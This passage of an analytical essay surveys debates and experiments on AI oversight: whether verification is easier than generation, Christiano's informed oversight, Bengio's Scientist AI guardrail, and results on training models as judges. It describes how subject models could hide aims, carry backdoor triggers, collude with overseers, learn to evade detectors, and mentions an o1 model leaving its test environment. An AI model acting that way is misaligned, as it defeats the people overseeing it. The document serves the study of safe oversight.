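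Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between Wentworth's and Christiano's views on AI. Wentworth believes that most goods in an ordinary house have flaws that make life worse without buyers noticing. For example, a badly placed desk and screen cause neck pain only hours later, so people don't connect the two. Wentworth expects alignment work that people delegate to AIs to have the same kind of flaws, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

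One commenter objected that Wentworth had refuted the claim that verification is easy, when Christiano claims only that it is easier than generation. A chair with hidden flaws is still worth buying if finding the flaws would take less effort than making a better chair. Another commenter accused Wentworth of going from the claim that some properties are hard to verify to the claim that all or most of the important ones are. Wentworth denied making the stronger claim and replied that a single property that is both hard to verify and necessary for human survival is enough to block delegation, however many other properties are easy to check. This reply is good if such a property exists, and the absence of a hidden plan is an obvious candidate.

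Complexity theory probably can't settle the matter. The discussion of Wentworth's essay includes the example of choosing the best refrigerator according to one's own long-term values. This choice isn't in NP, because nobody can write down the test that the best refrigerator would pass. Another commenter pointed out that the difficulty has nothing to do with computing power, since a shopper with a formula for scoring refrigerators could score them all and pick the best. Some oversight questions may be similar. If people can't specify what would count as an AI subtly manipulating them, the relation between P and NP doesn't help either side.

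### Evidence of a flaw and evidence of safety

The most useful point from these exchanges is that an example can prove a flaw exists but can't prove there are none. Christiano observed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one, because somebody can point to the line and carry out the attack. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for C programs that seem innocent but secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out.

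If an overseer reports a flaw and supplies a working attack, developers can test the attack themselves instead of trusting the overseer. This removes part of the chicken-and-egg problem, but developers still have to trust an overseer that reports nothing, since it might be concealing what it found.

MIRI describes how two AIs might collude. An AI that secretly wants to make staples designs some nanotechnology, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. This works only if the checker can verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, which Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences can't do. If so, the risk of such collusion is a reason to prefer overseers with limited general capability.

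Even when an honest overseer reports no problem, there may still be one. A commenter on Wentworth's counterexample pointed out that people could keep fixing the problems an AI names without ever having reason to believe that the system does exactly what they want. Another commenter compared showing that a plan contains no hidden message, which means ruling out every way of hiding one, to showing that no exam timetable works, which means ruling out all 10^200 of them. Deciding whether some actions are the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be harder still, and the commenter likened it to deciding whether a player can force a win in a complicated game.

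For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Then one of them found a mistake in it. Others could check the mistake once it had been pointed out, but until then experts had taken their failure to find one as evidence that there wasn't one.

When an overseer searches a model for hidden aims and finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the overseer finds such aims when they exist. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the subject model has a hidden aim. If the overseer finds 90% of hidden aims, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If it finds only 30%, the chance falls only to about 15%. Developers can measure this detection rate on aims they have planted, but not on kinds of aims that nobody has thought of. The case for general competence is most convincing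 here. A narrow overseer can still find many real flaws, but people could rely on a search that finds nothing only if the overseer were good at finding every kind of flaw the subject might have.

### How much the overseer has to know

Being smarter than the subject isn't enough either, as Christiano's informed oversight problem shows. The reference page *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An agent A produces an action y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer B, who wants A to maximise the action's true value, U(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that nothing A knows would improve the estimate, A does best by maximising U. If A knows something relevant that B doesn't, A may get a higher reward for an action that only looks good.

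Suppose an agent asked to write an original story copies one from an obscure book. An overseer that writes better than the agent may still reward the plagiarism because it hasn't read the book. Christiano's higher-stakes example is an agent that defends a computer network. If the overseer gives a high reward whenever it concludes that no attack took place, the agent can earn the reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. The overseer might see every bit that crosses the network and still not know what those bits do.

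Christiano argues that if the overseer rewarded only what it understood, its agent would lose out to less restricted agents, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. Asking the agent to explain itself may not be enough either. The overseer needs to hear what is wrong with an action as well as what is right with it, and the agent has no incentive to volunteer the flaws. Some of the agent's knowledge also comes from complicated regularities in its training data, which an explanation may not convey.

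Christiano therefore looked for an overseer that knows everything the agent knows, and called this property universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal with respect to a class of programs if people would trust its beliefs over the beliefs of any program in the class. Suppose such an overseer sets the reward for each action a at

r(a) = E[U(a)]

where E is the expected value according to the overseer's own beliefs. If the agent chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ has the higher reward, then the overseer expects a₁ to be better. People who trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's should expect the same.

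This demands less than an overseer that is more capable than the agent at everything, in two ways. In the practical version, the overseer can examine the agent's computation and has to outdo only that agent. Christiano also says the overseer needs to know what the agent knows, which is less than fully understanding what the agent does. Linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though running it is much easier than working out the line by hand. An overseer could likewise share an agent's knowledge without repeating the long training that produced it.

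This still demands a lot of a specialised overseer. If the subject designs proteins, drafts contracts and defends networks, the overseer has to understand the relevant facts in all three fields, which would be hard for a model that had learned only about the internals of AI systems. Christiano's argument supports the view that oversight takes broad knowledge, but gives much less support to the view that it takes agentic ability.

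An overseer that knows everything the subject knows can still miss misbehaviour. An agent might behave well until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number, and then turn on its operators. It behaves perfectly throughout training, and it can't really be said to know what it will do later. An overseer searching for the input that triggers the change would have to factor the number. Christiano proposes letting the overseer describe the situation ("the agent sees that somebody has factored the number") without constructing it. The overseer would then need tools for working out from the agent's internals how the agent would respond to that description.

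William Saunders, later an author of OpenAI's study of self-critique, suggested a way to manage with a less informed overseer. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* takes up an idea from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, that punishments should be more severe when detection is less certain. The overseer needs only some chance, p, of detecting a forbidden action, and the penalty is inversely proportional to p. If the action gains the agent g when it goes undetected, a penalty F makes it unprofitable on average when

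(1 − p) × g − p × F < 0

Suppose the overseer compares each story with one book picked at random from a library of a million. If a plagiarised story gains the agent 1 point, the penalty must exceed 999,999 points to deter plagiarism. The overseer needs hardly any literary knowledge. But the agent would have to plagiarise about a million times, on average, before it was first penalised, so it might never learn to stop during training. False alarms would also be very damaging. With a penalty of a million points, wrongly flagging one honest story in a million would make the agent lose an average of 1 point per honest story, as much as it gains from plagiarism. Copied passages cause few false alarms because anyone can compare the two texts. The method looks much less practical for a hidden aim that leaves no such easily checked evidence.

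### Building up from simple checks

A reader asked Steinhardt how to train overseers on tasks that aren't easy to verify, such as detecting cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Steinhardt appealed to compositionality, hoping that complex properties are built from simpler concepts that people can verify. If so, an overseer that understood each concept and how they fit together could follow complicated reasoning that nobody can check directly.

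In Soares's story, however, each part is innocent and only their combination is deceptive, so an overseer that examined the parts separately would find nothing. It would have to notice that the weights in the abstract network represent how carefully the operators check, and that the search is using them to choose when to make the long request. A thousand reasoning habits can form about 166 million groups of three, but the overseer wouldn't have to anticipate them all. It would only have to follow the combination that the subject actually used. Steinhardt's reply is therefore reasonable wherever the overseer can reliably read the subject's internals, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so for reasoning this complicated.

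The other difficulty is that the subject may change in response to the overseer. MIRI warns that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Suppose a subject cheats in two equally common ways, and the overseer catches the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so it catches half of the cheating overall. If training on its reports eliminates the first kind of cheating and leaves the second, the overseer will catch only 10% of what remains, even though it is no worse than before.

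Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to keep retraining the AI until the alarms stop. They think it is far easier to train an AI to fool its monitors than to give it good aims. The reader who questioned Steinhardt made the related point that as a subject grows more capable, it could learn to deceive an overseer that is superhuman at grading. If developers used the overseer only for audits and not for training, the subject would learn less about it, but the overseer would also be less useful.

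Steinhardt agreed with much of this, but doubted that developers should keep relying on training that rewards and penalises behaviour. An overseer that could trace bad behaviour to the data that caused it would let them correct the data instead. The subject would then face less direct pressure to hide its reasoning from the overseer, although some of that pressure would return if developers kept changing the data until the overseer found nothing.

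## The view that an overseer may know a great deal so long as it does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts that an overseer needs broad understanding but denies that this understanding makes it an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without trying to change it. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea.

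The proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a brilliant person who is completely paralysed has almost none. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program that plays to win has such a preference, but a program that only estimates each side's chances doesn't. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) holds that even understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can be separated from preferences in this way.

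### How Scientist AI would work

In the 2025 design, a world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The weight of a theory T depends on how well it predicts the data D and on how briefly it can be stated:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival must fit the data 1,024 times better to get the same weight. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against theories that contain a hidden agenda, because an agenda takes extra bits to describe.

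The inference machine estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over all the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Nobody could compute this sum exactly, so a neural network would approximate it. The network would keep no memory between questions, which is meant to stop it from carrying a plan from one answer to the next.

The data need special treatment because people write many false or self-serving things. An ordinary language model learns to continue such text. Scientist AI would instead record that a certain person wrote a sentence, and treat its truth as a separate, open question. LawZero calls this contextualization. A predictor trained on a swindler's letters should then learn how swindlers behave without learning to write like one. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that models trained on text about bad behaviour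 become more likely to behave badly themselves.

The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that training must never favour one version of the predictor over another because of what its answers bring about. If two versions forecast elections equally well, but one makes forecasts that help a particular party, training must not favour either. This condition, called consequence invariance, rules out the common practice of rewarding a chatbot for answers that people like. It would probably also rule out Transluce's plan to reward an overseer for prompts that draw bad behaviour out of a subject model. In LawZero's design, separate code that people can inspect would run this kind of search, and the predictor would only supply probabilities.

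### A guardrail with numbers

A guardrail is an overseer that checks another system's proposed actions before they take effect. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that an action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is above a threshold.

All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. An AI agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes to delete a folder of old files. The guardrail gives a 90% probability to the theory that the files are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. It gives 8% to the theory that some are the only copies of patients' records, which raises the chance of harm to 30%. The remaining 2% goes to the theory that the agent is destroying evidence of its own misconduct, with a 75% chance of harm. The overall estimate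 is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.75 ≈ 0.04

With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A guardrail that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion. The main safety advantage of averaging over theories is that it can catch risks the most likely theory misses.

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions. The guardrail estimates a 0.1% chance of harm for 9,000 of them, 4% for 800, 20% for 150 and 80% for 50. If these estimates are accurate, 111 of the actions are harmful. The threshold determines how many of those 111 get through and how many harmless actions the guardrail stops.

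| Threshold | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 102 | 9 | 898 |
| 10% | 70 | 41 | 130 |
| 50% | 40 | 71 | 10 |

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the guardrail should block any output with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some rules, no guardrail can avoid both kinds of mistake. When no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks a rule, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof doesn't show how often a real guardrail would go wrong.

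More knowledge can improve a guardrail's trade-off. A guardrail that used only the overall rate of harm would estimate 1.11% for every action. This estimate would be accurate on average but useless, because any threshold would block either every action or none. To do better, the guardrail needs knowledge of hospitals, software and the ways agents misbehave. Bengio and colleagues go further and require it to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get round it.

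The 2026 paper refines the rule by comparing the action with doing nothing. The guardrail blocks when

log-odds(harm if allowed) − log-odds(harm if blocked) ≥ α

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is the threshold. If the hospital faces a 4% risk with the deletion and 1% without it, the difference is about 1.4. A rise from 0.01% to 0.04% gives almost the same figure, so the rule responds to how many times riskier the action makes things. It also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which would be wrong if the disk were about to fill up and halt the hospital's systems.

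An agent could also divide a harmful plan into small steps. If each of 1,000 actions independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, every action falls below a 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 63%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the risks of individually acceptable steps can add up. They suggest a budget for the total risk, but leave the details to future work.

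### Whether the predictor could be dangerous by itself

A guardrail is only as good as its estimates, and a predictor with a hidden aim could give low ones on purpose. The 2026 paper's central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that lets through more than an acceptable amount of added risk:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. Training loss here measures a predictor's distance from the ideal answers. The proof takes a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is difficult, and nobody can compute either directly.

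Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's messages to each user. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors often share a cause, so a predictor that wrongly rated flattery as harmless might make all 10,000.

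The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. This is a serious gap for oversight, since a harm that the guardrail fails to foresee is as bad as one it conceals. The argument is about whether the predictor would deliberately mislead people, and they would still need evidence that it knows enough.

Most of this is still theory. The 2026 paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. In a November interview with CBS News, *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026), Bengio says that LawZero has moved towards shorter-term goals because dangerous systems seem likely to arrive sooner than expected. One goal is to demonstrate a way of training AI that doesn't lead to cheating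 almost systematically.

The 2025 paper already included a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model so that it could explain and estimate risks. That would be much quicker than training a predictor from scratch, but the guardrail would inherit the frontier model's agentic abilities and any human-like drives.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The main objection is that anyone with a good predictor can easily make an agent out of it. A short program could list possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the best one:

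next action = the action a with the highest P(goal | a, everything seen so far)

The program then adds the result to its record and queries the predictor again. The predictor needs no goal or memory of its own, because the program supplies the goal and keeps the record. If the predictor contains the knowledge needed to break into a bank's computers, the combined system may be able to break in.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could build such an agent, deliberately or by accident, and they propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to check the questions and answers for danger. They also call for security measures, laws and treaties, because a thief who stole the predictor's weights could run it without this check.

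LawZero replies that a wrapped predictor may still be safer than an ordinary agent, because its goals are written in a program that people can read, whereas an agent trained by reward may have picked up goals that nobody wrote down. This is a good reply to concerns about accidents, where the developer wants to know what the system is pursuing, but readable goals do not stop a developer from writing a harmful one.

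Even a careful user may get the honest answer that the best plan is to let the AI act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that someone who asks an AI for the best plan is asking it to make good use of every available resource, and the AI itself is one of the most useful.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that competition would push people the same way. Gwern is answering an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's "tool AI" would work out the best action and display it, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent would work out the same action and execute it. Gwern replies that people want to arrive at their destination, not to receive directions. People are also slow, so if a human reviewer takes up half the time of every decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall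 speed.

The economic argument is weaker against a guardrail than against a tool, because a guardrail can let the agent act without a person approving each step. But a guardrail as capable as the agent might cost about as much to run, and a company under pressure could be tempted to use a cheaper one or check fewer actions.

Gwern's technical argument is a bigger threat to LawZero's plan. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Gwern argues that, given enough data, an agent should do at least as well as a tool, and often better, because it can always decline to act. If agents do become better at understanding the world, a non-agentic guardrail will not meet Bengio's own requirement that it be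 at least as capable as they are.

LawZero replies that much of this activity doesn't need a system with preferences about the world. Separate code can search databases and run calculations for the predictor. Another component can propose the experiments that would most reduce uncertainty between theories, and people can carry them out. However, the predictor can't learn by trial and error from the effects of its own answers, and it is unclear how much this would limit it. Language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, which supports Bengio's view. The large gains in reasoning and coding that reinforcement learning has since brought support Gwern's, although some of them come from training on problems with checkable answers, which needs no contact with the outside world.

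Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can choose to get an AI that is only a tool. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of their book's online supplement, they argue that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective. One of their examples is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. OpenAI trained o1 with rewards for results, so the case is weak evidence about a predictor trained without such rewards. Gwern provides more relevant evidence, observing that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Contextualization is meant to prevent that kind of imitation, so its lack of a finished algorithm is a major weakness.

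### What this view gives up

Bengio largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much an overseer must understand. Bengio and colleagues write that their system would be non-agentic "not because it lacks general intelligence". They agree with Steinhardt that a different kind of training could produce a useful overseer without the most dangerous features of ordinary AI agents, but they don't expect narrow data to achieve this.

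Accepting this view therefore means giving up "below danger", the claim that the overseer's general capability stays under a dangerous level. Scientist AI would know as much and reason as well as the most capable system it guards, and its safety would depend on its lack of goals. Its agentic ability might not be low either. Bowman and colleagues' definition counts any ability that a modest intervention would bring out, so a predictor already has agentic ability if a short program can turn it into a skilled agent.

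The system doesn't meet the "no help to builders" condition either, since the 2025 paper lists helping people build superintelligent AI more safely as one of its three main uses. "No gain" hardly applies to the long-term design, because a predictor trained from scratch has no earlier general-purpose model to compare it with. It does apply to the short-term guardrail, which starts from a frontier model.

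## Does training a model to judge make it better at solving and acting?

Several groups of researchers have trained models to judge and then tested them on other tasks. Most of them wanted to make the models better at solving problems and weren't studying oversight. In most of the experiments, the trained judges got better at solving problems, usually by a few points. Where the researchers measured both skills, judging improved more than solving.

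To show whether training a model to judge improves its solving or acting, an experiment has to test the starting checkpoint as well as the trained judge. The reward should depend only on the model's verdicts, since a model that practises solving during training is likely to improve at solving anyway. The training critiques also shouldn't come from a stronger model, because the judge may learn some of that model's mathematics as well as its way of criticising. Few of the experiments meet all these conditions.

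### Judging mathematics

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each step the model attempted a batch of maths problems, and a program compared its answers with the correct ones. The researchers dropped problems on which every attempt had failed and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The model then saw a problem with one of its own answers and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers rewarded it for correct verdicts but not for correct solutions. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model for the same 1,000 steps with a reward for correct solutions.

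In the table, the solving score is the average percentage of correct answers across six maths tests. The judging score is the percentage of correct verdicts on a different model's solutions.

| Parameters | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
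| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

On average, the judges solved problems about as well as the models trained on solving, and they used less text. The 7-billion-parameter judge used about 1,150 tokens per problem, compared with 4,460 for its counterpart trained on solving. The judge scored 3.8 points higher than that counterpart on a set of 500 competition problems but 6.4 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a much harder contest.

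If training didn't improve the solver, a judge that matches it hasn't improved either, and the table doesn't include the untrained solving scores needed to check. Chen and colleagues tabulate those only for the smallest model, on four of the six tests. These scores use a majority vote, in which the model attempts each problem many times and its most common answer counts. The untrained model averaged about 23%, the solving-trained copy also about 23%, and the judge about 25%. The judge therefore gained only about 2 points, and it beat the solver partly because training to solve had almost no effect on this model's score.

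In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the missing baseline for a larger model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. They fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning to produce their starting checkpoint, then trained that checkpoint to judge solutions to maths problems. Some of the solutions were its own and the rest came from a smaller model. The reward again depended only on the verdict.

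| | Starting checkpoint | After training to judge | After training to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five maths tests | 74.0 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Average of five other tests | 74.5 | 77.8 | 73.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 63.0 | 66.9 | 61.2 |
| Following instructions | 80.6 | 85.9 | 79.9 |
| Coding | 57.4 | 61.4 | 58.2 |

Training the model to judge maths problems improved its mathematics nearly as much as training it to solve them. It also improved coding, science and instruction-following, which training on solving mostly did not. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that learning to judge improves other abilities, because the training used no critiques from a stronger model and did not reward solutions.

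Duo and colleagues read the same result more negatively. They conclude that better judging does not reliably produce better solving, because the judge scored well below a model trained first to judge and then to solve, which averaged 79.8 in mathematics. That is the right comparison for a developer choosing how to train problem-solvers. But to find out whether learning to judge improved solving at all, the judge should be compared with its starting checkpoint, which it beat on nine of the ten tests.

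### Judging answers about images

*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, to judge answers to questions about pictures. Each of the 40,000 training examples had a picture, a question, two answers and a label recording which answer was better. The labels came from people or GPT models. The researchers removed GPT's explanations of its choices from the data so that the model would have to produce its own reasoning. Nine-tenths of the reward was for agreeing with the label, and one-tenth was for following a set format in which reasoning came before the answer.

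The model's average on two tests of judging rose from 61.3 to 68.1. Its average on all 24 tests, including those two, rose from 54.28 to 57.38, or 3.1 points. The 5.7% gain in the paper's abstract appears to be this same increase relative to the original score. Including the judging tests slightly overstates the transfer to other tasks. Without them, and with the original model also told to reason first, the average rose from about 53.7 to 56.4. The gains were fairly even, from 1.6 points on charts to 3.9 on questions about videos.

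Wang and colleagues also tried the older method, supervised fine-tuning, with GPT's explanations left in. Four versions of the training gave overall averages between 53.6 and 54.4, compared with 54.3 for the untrained model. But judging improved by only 1.2 points at most, so there was little new judging skill to transfer.

Judging and performance on the other tasks both improved for about the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, judging fluctuated, while performance on the other tasks peaked at around step 350 and then began to fall. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. If so, much longer training as a judge might reduce a model's general ability, as narrow training often does.

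### Judging actions and taking them

Gains in acting matter more for safety than gains in mathematics, but there is less evidence about them. Wang and colleagues tested their image judge as an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. Its success rate rose from 2.7% to 3.5% on OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer tasks, and from 14.0% to 16.3% on Online-Mind2Web, which tests tasks on websites. The model remained a very poor agent, and we can't conclude much about agentic ability from gains this small.

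In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at acting more directly. They took records of experts completing tasks in simulated environments and, at each step, asked an untrained model what it would do. When its choice differed from the expert's, they paired the two actions. They then showed the model both actions in random order, along with the task and recent history, and rewarded it for picking the expert's action. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and they repeated the experiment on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

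ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, such as cleaning a spoon and putting it on the dining table. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld has simple science experiments. The figures below are success rates, except for ScienceWorld, where they are scores out of 100. Imitation means training the model to reproduce the expert's actions directly.

| Test | Qwen3-8B: untrained | Judge | Imitation | Olmo: untrained | Judge | Imitation |
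|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 50.0 | 62.1 | 85.7 | 11.9 | 16.9 | 62.6 |
| ALFWorld, new settings | 39.3 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 57.0 |
| WebShop | 15.5 | 21.5 | 28.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 12.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 18.7 | 30.0 | 21.9 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 8.1 |

Qwen became a clearly better agent without any reward for completing a task. On ScienceWorld it outperformed the model that had imitated the experts. On ALFWorld it gained 12 points in familiar settings, compared with 36 from imitation. Some of these figures are noisy. The judge's ALFWorld score in familiar settings had a standard deviation of about 8 points over three test runs, and the untrained model did better on WebShop, at 18.2, when not asked to reason first. Olmo gained about 5 points on familiar ALFWorld tasks and nearly 6 on ScienceWorld, but showed no clear gain on the others.

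These results probably overstate how much judging by itself teaches a model to act. Liu and colleagues required the judge to write out the action it preferred rather than answer "Action 1" or "Action 2". The training therefore rewarded the model for writing the expert's action in the situation where the expert took it, which is close to training it to act. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it also gave a tenth of the full reward for writing any other permitted action. A developer who wanted an overseer with little agentic ability could easily avoid this by asking for the action's number instead.

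The effect on general reasoning was small. Liu and colleagues took the Qwen judge trained only on household tasks and tested it on maths and science. It scored 87.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, against 86.9% for the untrained model, a difference of four problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 53.4% against 51.5%, a gain about as large as the untrained model's variation between runs. Neither gain would be surprising if the training had no effect.

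Learning to judge also helped Qwen benefit from later imitation training, an effect that testing the judge alone would miss. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen first to judge and then to imitate, it scored 32.9 on ScienceWorld. It scored 22.0 when they spent the same total amount of training on imitation alone. So even an overseer that is a mediocre agent might be a better starting point for training an agent than its original checkpoint.

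### How much more judging improved

Steinhardt aimed only to partially decouple oversight from capabilities. Three of the experiments measured both, and in each, judging improved by more percentage points than the other skill.

| Experiment | Judging, before and after | Other skill, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, smallest model | 45.6 → 62.3 | Maths, majority vote: 23 → 25 |
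| Wang and colleagues | 62.0 → 68.1 | 22 image and video tests: 53.7 → 56.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 45.0 → 86.5 | ALFWorld: 50.0 → 62.1 |

In the third row, the judging score is the share of 400 new pairs on which the model chose the expert's action. The untrained model chose correctly less than half the time, probably because the other action in each pair was the kind it would have chosen itself. With training, its judging improved more than three times as much as its acting.

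The comparison is rough, because two percentage points on a hard maths test can represent more progress than ten on an easy test of judging. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if training on one skill mainly improves that skill and improves others a little. It supports Steinhardt's modest aim and counts against the stronger hope that other skills wouldn't improve at all.

### Stronger teachers and mixed training data

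The largest reported gain is in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), but the researchers trained smaller models to reproduce critiques written by a stronger one, GPT-4o. The critiques covered 50,000 answers, mostly to mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six maths tests rose from 37.8 to 57.1. GPT-4o's critiques identify errors and often include corrections, so training a model to write such critiques also trains it in mathematics.

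Wang, Yue and Chen partly controlled for this by training another copy on GPT-4o's solutions to the same questions. That copy reached 50.4, so about 6.7 points of the gain seem to come from learning from critiques instead of solutions. On the more general Qwen2.5-7B, the solutions didn't help, while the critiques raised the score by 11 points. When the critiques came from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 52.0. Training on worked solutions cannot explain the result, because the main experiment used none, and adding 50,000 of them lowered the score to 54.8.

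The evidence that critiques make good teaching material is therefore fairly strong. It is much weaker evidence about an overseer that learns from its own attempts, because that overseer has no one else's mathematics to copy. The starting checkpoints were also base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement could come from learning to set out an answer properly.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, trained models on a mixture in which four-fifths of the data rewarded solving and the rest rewarded judging programs. Those programs came from a model that solved fewer of the training problems than the smaller of the two starting checkpoints (32% against 44%), so there was no stronger teacher. Qwen3-4B's average on coding tests rose from 44.8 to 47.2 with the mixture and to 45.7 with solving data alone. On four kinds of logic puzzle, its average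 rose from 46.7 to 52.8 with the mixture and to 48.8 with solving data alone. Adding judging to solving practice helped, but this comparison can't show what judging does without solving practice.

Ruan and colleagues did run that test, and it produced the clearest null result in this literature. With judging data only, Qwen3-4B averaged 44.5 on the coding tests, slightly below its untrained score of 44.8. The average includes a gain of 2.4 points on one test, as large as the gain from solving data, and a loss of 3.3 on another that has especially hard problems. They suspect that the model got into the habit of evaluating programs instead of writing complete ones. If they're right, learning to judge may have improved the model's coding ability somewhat, and a little practice at writing programs might reveal the improvement.

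The model trained on the mixture judged its own finished programs poorly. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each problem and criticise each one 64 times, then chose the program with the most favourable verdicts. The chosen programs were no better than its ordinary ones. So practice at judging can make a model better at solving problems without making it useful for overseeing its own work, which is the reverse of what Steinhardt wants.

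### Whether solving teaches judging

Chen and colleagues claim that transfer goes mainly in one direction, with learning to judge improving solving but not the reverse. The results for their two smaller models fit this claim. Training to solve raised the smallest model's judging score by only 0.4 points and lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's by 4.6. But training to solve raised the largest model's judging score by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. Three models are too few to tell whether the asymmetry disappears as models grow or whether one of the results is a fluke.

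The results from image models give the claim more support. Wang and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to solve problems. All four were worse judges than the original, which averaged 61.3. Three scored between 53.9 and 59.8, and the fourth scored 32.3. Further training as a judge raised one model's judging score from 57.2 to 64.9.

One plausible reason is that a solver is rewarded for producing good answers and never has to reject bad ones, so it may learn methods that usually work without learning how they fail. A judge trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers has to learn what wrong ones look like, and it can use that knowledge on its own work.

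If good solvers are often poor judges, then training specialised overseers can add judging skill that general progress doesn't provide. But training a model to judge also tends to make it better at solving.

### Why practice at judging helps with solving

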